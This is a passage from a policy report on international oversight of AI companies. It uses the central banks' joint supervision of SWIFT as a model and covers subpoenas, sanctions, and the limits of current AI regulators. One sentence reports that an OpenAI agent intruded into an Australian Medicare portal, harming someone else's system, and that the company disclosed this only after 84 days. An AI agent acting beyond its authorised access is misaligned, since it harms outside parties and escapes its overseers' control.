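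The other proposal came from the companies. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had a working lunch with the G7 leaders at their summit in France in June. According to the German Marshall Fund, the executives called for a US-led international coalition that would set binding safety standards for frontier AI, organise access to advanced models, keep chips from adversaries and cooperate against cyberattacks and bioterrorism. RUSI reports that the meeting was inconclusive and that the leaders didn't discuss the order that, days earlier, had shut down Fable 5.

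Such a coalition would have more weight than a working group, and its members might get dependable access in return for following its rules. Some would also have bargaining power. The German Marshall Fund notes that American controls need help from Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea because these countries control parts of the chip supply chain. But the companies' home state would be in charge of the coalition, and that state was what most worried the other governments in June. A state with no essential part of the supply chain, such as Chile or Rwanda, would have little to offer in return for membership. It might have to follow access rules that its supplier's government wrote on the supplier's advice.

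Other efforts aim to include more countries. Uuk reports that the EU is raising the subject at the G20 and the United Nations as well as the G7, and that Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. A UN forum would give Rwanda a voice, though nearly 200 states would be slow to agree. The German Marshall Fund already considers the existing export control groups too slow because they decide by consensus.

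### Who can see, test, stop and compensate

The table compares what each body can do about a provider. "By agreement" means that the company can refuse.

| Body | See inside the company | Test a model | Stop a model | Compensate people harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office and Commission | Yes, by legal demand | Yes, including the weights | Yes, in the EU | No |
| US Commerce Department, including CAISI | By agreement | By agreement | Yes, through export controls | No |
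| Other safety institutes, such as Britain's | By agreement | By agreement | No | No |
| International network of institutes | Only what members share | Jointly, by agreement or with open weights | No | No |
| Embedded evaluators | By agreement | By agreement | No | No |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Internal controls, by agreement | Not stated | No | No |
| Transatlantic working group (proposed) | Not stated | Not stated | No, but it could discuss a cut-off | No |
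| US-led coalition (proposed) | Not stated | Not stated | Perhaps, through binding rules | Not stated |

The last column is nearly empty because these bodies supervise companies and do not decide compensation claims. Article 101 provides for fines but not for payments to victims, so someone injured by a model has to go to court. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, should make that easier for Europeans because they treat software as a product. But they cover harm such as injury and property damage, and would not help a family whose benefit claim a ministry wrongly refused on a model's advice.

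None of these bodies is responsible for monitoring a provider's combined effect on all its client governments, and a problem can be too small for any one government to notice. Suppose ten benefits offices in ten countries use the same model, and each makes 10,000 decisions a month, of which 200 are normally wrong. An update raises the number of errors to 230 in every office. If the errors are independent, chance alone typically moves each office's figure by about 14, so a manager could attribute the increase to chance. Across all ten offices, the total rises from 2,000 to 2,300, while chance would typically move it by only about 44, so anyone with all ten sets of figures would see that something had changed.

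The AI Act comes closest to covering this. Its definition of systemic risk includes a significant effect on the EU market because of a model's reach, and heavy reliance by many public bodies on one model could arguably qualify. The AI Office might then use Article 91 to ask a company how it had assessed the risk that an update would mislead several governments at once. Nothing suggests that the Commission has asked this. The dangers the Commission names for the most advanced models are weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Articles 92 and 93 also refer to risk "at Union level", so errors in Nairobi or Santiago would count only if they affected Europe too. Military uses wouldn't count anywhere. If the Commission did find a pattern of errors, it would have to protect the company's business secrets when telling anyone else.

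The Act also gives a right to complain to "downstream providers", organisations that build a model into their own systems. A ministry in Madrid that had built its own assistant on GPT could probably complain, but a ministry in Nairobi probably could not, because its assistant isn't on the European market.

None of the other arrangements addresses the problem. Institutes test individual models but don't examine the set of governments that depend on them. The White House Accord covers a company's internal controls, the transatlantic group would deal with disputes between two powers, and the coalition would deal with access and standards. To monitor the combined effect, a body would need to know which governments use which version of a model and for what, and at present only the provider is likely to have most of that information. The body would also need error figures from the governments,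 which they may be embarrassed to share. All of them would have to trust it with both kinds of information, a kind of trust that the central banks that jointly oversee the SWIFT network have had to earn.

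## SWIFT: one private network overseen by many states

SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, is a Belgian company that carries messages about payments between banks. Like the AI companies, it is a private supplier that governments everywhere depend on, but a group of central banks has jointly overseen it since 1998, with access to its internal workings.

### What SWIFT carries

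SWIFT carries payment instructions but holds no money. Suppose an importer in Santiago owes a coffee exporter in Nairobi $50,000. Their banks have no accounts with each other, but both keep dollars at a bank in New York. The Santiago bank sends the New York bank a SWIFT message asking it to move $50,000 to the Nairobi bank's account. The New York bank changes the two balances and notifies the Nairobi bank through SWIFT, and the Nairobi bank pays the exporter. SWIFT spares the banks from having to check who wrote each message and whether anyone altered it, as they would with email.

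According to the National Bank of Belgium's *Swift* (2024), about 11,800 users in more than 200 countries sent 11.9 billion messages over the network in 2023. Countries depend on SWIFT because everyone else uses it. Russia and China have built their own networks, but a bank that used only one of those would lose its easiest way of reaching most of the world's banks.

SWIFT is a cooperative owned by 2,335 of its users. It recalculates their shares every three years. The more a country's banks use the network, the more shares they hold and the more directors they can put on the 25-member board. Banks in London or New York therefore have much more say than banks in Kigali. The owners elect the board that runs the company, and the central banks oversee it. SWIFT's description of itself as "governed by the world's central banks" therefore overstates the central banks' role.

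### How the central banks oversee it

The National Bank of Belgium is the lead overseer because SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium. A team at the bank monitors the company every day. The bank works with the European Central Bank and the other central banks of the G10, a group of rich countries that has 11 members despite its name: Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States.

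Specialists from these central banks do the technical work and report to senior officials in the Oversight Group, which decides what to examine and what to recommend. A smaller group takes the recommendations to SWIFT's board and managers. Since 2012 a wider forum has let central banks from other G20 countries discuss the conclusions and priorities. Seats in the forum depend partly on a country's share of SWIFT's traffic, so most small countries have none.

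The overseers judge SWIFT against five "high-level expectations", which international standard-setters wrote for all critical suppliers to the financial system:

1. Risk identification and management: the company knows what could go wrong and prepares for it.
2. Information security: it protects its data and systems.
3. Reliability and resilience: the service stays available and recovers quickly from a failure.
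4. Technology planning: it plans changes to its technology well in advance.
5. Communication with users: it tells customers what they need to know to manage their own risks.

In 2023, for example, the Oversight Group chose to examine how SWIFT manages risks from its suppliers, such as an attacker hiding harmful code in a supplier's software update. The overseers read SWIFT's policies, then spent a week interviewing its staff, with help from several other central banks. SWIFT had only one inspection, and the other central banks didn't have to carry out their own.

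Until recently, this oversight rested on agreements and on persuasion, which central bankers call "moral suasion". SWIFT signed a memorandum of understanding with the National Bank, which signed further memoranda with the other central banks. These let the National Bank receive SWIFT's confidential documents and share information with the other central banks. If SWIFT had refused a recommendation, the overseers would have had little legal power to enforce it. Persuasion probably worked better than this suggests, because many of SWIFT's owners are banks that the same central banks supervise, and those banks had their own reasons to want a reliable network.

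The overseers' work on fraud shows how much they can achieve by persuasion. In 2016 thieves broke into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank, sent false SWIFT messages to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and stole $81 million. SWIFT's network had worked correctly, but SWIFT then introduced security rules for its customers. The overseers review these rules every year. The National Bank of Belgium wrote in its 2024 report that no customer had reported an incident involving a fraudulent message since the start of 2021. That is an impressive record, though it covers only incidents that customers reported to SWIFT. The overseers also pressed SWIFT to share customers' security declarations with national bank supervisors, but the supervisors used them less than the overseers had hoped.

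### From persuasion to law

Belgium passed a law in April 2025 that makes many of the overseers' demands enforceable. Vincent Versluys, an IT risk analyst at the National Bank, gives three reasons in *The 2025 financial and market infrastructures and payment services report* (2025): SWIFT now uses more off-the-shelf technology, it sells more services that compete with other companies' products, and the political and regulatory environment has changed. The law was due to take effect in early 2026, and the National Bank expected to designate SWIFT under it that year. Nikolaï Boeckx, who leads the Bank's SWIFT team, had described the aim in Financial Forum as a "legal backstop", and the central banks still expect to settle most matters by discussion.

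The law covers any Belgian provider that handles at least a billion financial messages a year, which in practice means SWIFT. Its text, the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* (2025), includes several rules that governments might want for AI companies:

- SWIFT must report a major incident to the National Bank no later than the day it happens, and later explain its causes.
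- At least every three years, testers must attack its live systems the way real intruders would.
- It must publish non-discriminatory conditions for using the network, and give written reasons when it refuses someone.
- It must publish its prices and its policy on discounts.

OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the intrusion into the Medicare portal. A same-day rule copied from the Belgian wording would not have helped, because that wording defines a major incident as one that badly affects SWIFT's own operations, and OpenAI's agent harmed someone else's system.

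SWIFT helped to shape the law. Koen Van den Heuvel, the member of parliament who proposed it, told colleagues that he had consulted the National Bank and SWIFT's management at length. *Verslag van de eerste lezing* (Vermeersch and Piedboeuf, 2025), the report on the committee's debates, also records that another member, Lode Vereeck, was sceptical and asked what was actually wrong at SWIFT. The company's general counsel, Nathan Van De Velde, replied that the existing oversight was effective and that the law was not a reaction to recent events. In the explanatory notes to his bill, *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* (2024), Van den Heuvel says that voluntary oversight had reached its limits for some market infrastructures, but he doesn't name SWIFT as one of them.

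When SWIFT advises legislators on its own regulation, the risk is the same as in Anthropic's talks with Australia. But the Belgian committee questioned SWIFT's lawyer on the record, so anyone can now read what the company told the legislators. The committee also asked for outside opinions, including one from the campaign group Fairfin.

### The American subpoenas

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury wanted to trace terrorists' money. SWIFT kept a copy of every message at two sites, one in the Netherlands and one in Virginia, so details of a payment from Madrid to Milan were also stored in the United States. The Treasury used administrative subpoenas, which don't need a judge's approval, to demand large batches of these records. It relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president wide powers over foreign transactions during a declared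 emergency.

SWIFT complied, but negotiated some limits. The Treasury could search the data only in terrorism investigations, an outside auditor checked the searches, and SWIFT's own staff could watch them and stop any they thought improper. In 2002, the company also told the central banks that oversaw it about the arrangement. The banks decided that the matter fell outside their role of protecting financial stability, and kept it confidential.

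The public learned of the programme in June 2006 from the *New York Times* and other American newspapers. That September, Belgium's privacy commission concluded that SWIFT had broken data protection law, but after a fuller inquiry it closed the case in SWIFT's favour two years later. Meanwhile, SWIFT built a new data centre in Switzerland. From the start of 2010 it no longer stored messages between European banks in the United States, so the Treasury needed Europe's help to get them.

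That gave the EU a much stronger position. In February 2010 the European Parliament rejected a first agreement because it thought the privacy safeguards were too weak. A second one took effect in August. Under it, the Treasury must explain why it needs the data and keep each request as narrow as possible. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks the request before SWIFT has to comply. The Treasury can search only for people or organisations it already has reason to link to terrorism, and after five years it must delete any data it hasn't extracted. An EU representative in Washington can block a search.

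These safeguards had gaps. In its first inspection, the body that supervised data protection at Europol found that the written requests were too vague to check properly, yet Europol had approved them all. Europol receives leads from the programme, which gives it a reason to approve requests. In 2013, after press reports that the US National Security Agency was obtaining SWIFT data by other means, the European Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended. The European Commission kept it in force, saying it had found no evidence of a breach.

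Europeans gained safeguards because journalists revealed the subpoenas, the European Parliament had a veto over the data-transfer agreement, and SWIFT opened a data centre in Switzerland. SWIFT's joint overseers had known about the subpoenas four years before the public did. Moving data to Switzerland would not protect an American AI company's clients in the same way, because US authorities could still demand it from the company under the CLOUD Act.

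### Cutting off Iran and Russia

SWIFT has also cut off banks because governments demanded it. The table shows who was behind each decision.

| Date | Banks cut off | Who required it? | Under which law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | About 30 Iranian banks | The EU's member governments, acting through the Council | An EU sanctions decision, then Regulation 267/2012 |
| November 2018 | Several Iranian banks, including the central bank | Nobody with direct authority over SWIFT; the US Treasury threatened it with sanctions | US sanctions law, which EU law told European companies not to obey |
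| March and June 2022 | Seven Russian banks, then three more | The EU's member governments, acting through the Council | Amendments to Regulation 833/2014 |

The 2012 order was European, but the United States had pushed for it. Congress was then considering a bill to penalise SWIFT if it kept serving the Iranian banks. The banks returned to the network in 2016, after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme.

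In 2018 the United States left that nuclear deal and the EU stayed in. The EU expanded its "blocking statute", which forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. SWIFT suspended the Iranian banks anyway. It called this regrettable and said it was acting for the "stability and integrity of the wider global financial system", without citing the American sanctions. But those sanctions could have hit its directors and the large banks that own it, which need dollars, while the EU was unlikely to punish a company for giving in to them. Being based in Belgium and having European overseers did not protect SWIFT from the United States.

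After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU cut some Russian banks off from SWIFT, acting together with the United States, Britain and Canada. It initially spared Sberbank and Gazprombank, two of Russia's largest banks, because European countries used them to pay for oil and gas. Russia's central bank was a founding member of the wider forum of central banks, which began in 2012. Membership let it discuss SWIFT's security and planning but gave it no vote on sanctions.

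The banks cut off under EU law could go to court. Iran's Bank Mellat persuaded the EU's General Court in 2013 that the Council had not justified the sanctions against it. But the restrictions stayed in place while the Council appealed, and the bank regained access to SWIFT only when the nuclear deal took effect. A foreign ministry that lost Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 had no comparable case to bring, and a remedy that took nearly three years would have been useless to it.

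Enforcing sanctions can also expose a company's other customers to retaliation. In the same 2025 report, Versluys's colleague Filip Saffer describes the case of Euroclear, another Belgian company, which holds securities for banks and investors worldwide. After Euroclear froze Russian assets as the law required, Russia froze assets belonging to Euroclear's clients.

None of the five expectations concerns who may use the network, and central banks don't decide foreign policy, so it would be unfair to call any of this a failure of their oversight. Their job is to oversee reliability, and for that they gave a dozen authorities regular access to a company that most of those authorities could not have inspected alone. But a similar scheme for an AI company would not protect a member government from being cut off.

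### Why an AI company is harder to oversee

SWIFT's customers own it, and it does not try to maximise profit. OpenAI and Anthropic answer to investors, who may want faster releases or higher prices than a ministry would like. Customer ownership would change that, but it would not give small countries an equal say. If governments held shares in an AI company in proportion to their use of its models, the United States would probably have the largest stake and Rwanda almost none.

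SWIFT also has a narrow job. An overseer can check whether a message arrived once, on time and unaltered, and whether the service stayed up. A frontier model may draft letters, write software and advise on a treaty. It can give bad advice even when the service is running normally, so an overseer would need separate tests for each important use, in each language.

SWIFT changes slowly as well. The central banks last did a major review of their framework in 2005 and were still using that framework almost 20 years later. When SWIFT moved cross-border payments to a new message format, it ran the old and new formats side by side from March 2023 to November 2025. By contrast, Anthropic released Fable 5 only two months after Mythos Preview. An inspection that took a year to plan and write up might cover a model that customers no longer used. AI overseers would therefore have to inspect the company's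 procedures for testing and updating models, and test each important model quickly.

The hardest difference to work around is that SWIFT carries messages that others write, while an AI model produces the content itself. The central banks of China and the United States can agree that a payment message should arrive intact, but their governments would not agree on how a model should describe Taiwan, or on whether it should advise a third country to accept a Chinese port investment. Joint overseers could still measure whether a model scores the same proposal differently when only the sponsor's name changes, and publish any difference so that each government can judge how much it matters.

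### What governments could copy

A lead overseer would be useful, because a company is more likely to hand confidential documents to one authority it knows than to thirty. But the choice of lead matters more for AI than it did for SWIFT, whose lead overseer, Belgium, is a small country that could not impose sanctions with worldwide effect by itself. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the obvious lead would be the American testing centre CAISI, which belongs to the department that cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June. The other members would depend on CAISI to pass on information that might embarrass the US government. A second lead with legal powers of its own, such as the EU's AI Office, would reduce the risk that such information is withheld, though the company would then have two authorities to satisfy.

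Governments could copy the shared inspections almost directly. A team from several AI safety institutes could spend a week at a company examining, for instance, how it contains agents during training. Each participating government would get the full report, and others could get a version without details that would help an attacker. The reports would be especially useful to a country with no safety institute, which would otherwise have to rely on what the company told it.

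The forum would need a different rule for membership. One government might send 30 per cent of a company's public-sector requests but be able to switch supplier in a month, while another sends 0.1 per cent but runs most of its clinics on the model. A rule based on traffic would favour the first, although the second depends more on the company. Seats could go to any government that relies on the company for an essential service. The company could use the forum to announce which models it plans to retire, and members could compare their error figures before and after an update. This comparison might reveal small, simultaneous increases in errors that no single benefits office would notice.

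Members would also have to agree when to break confidentiality. The central banks kept quiet about the subpoenas because they saw them as somebody else's responsibility. An AI scheme could require the lead overseer to tell an affected government within, say, three days of learning that the company had breached that government's systems or handed over its data. A secrecy order from an American court could still stop the company from telling the overseer about a demand for data.

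Persuasion would be the hardest part to reproduce, because the central banks supervise many of SWIFT's owners, while governments have no similar power over the investors in OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments that are large customers could use their contracts instead. If Australia, Britain, Japan and a few others bought models only from companies that accepted joint inspections, refusing would be expensive, and smaller countries could read the results without bargaining for them.
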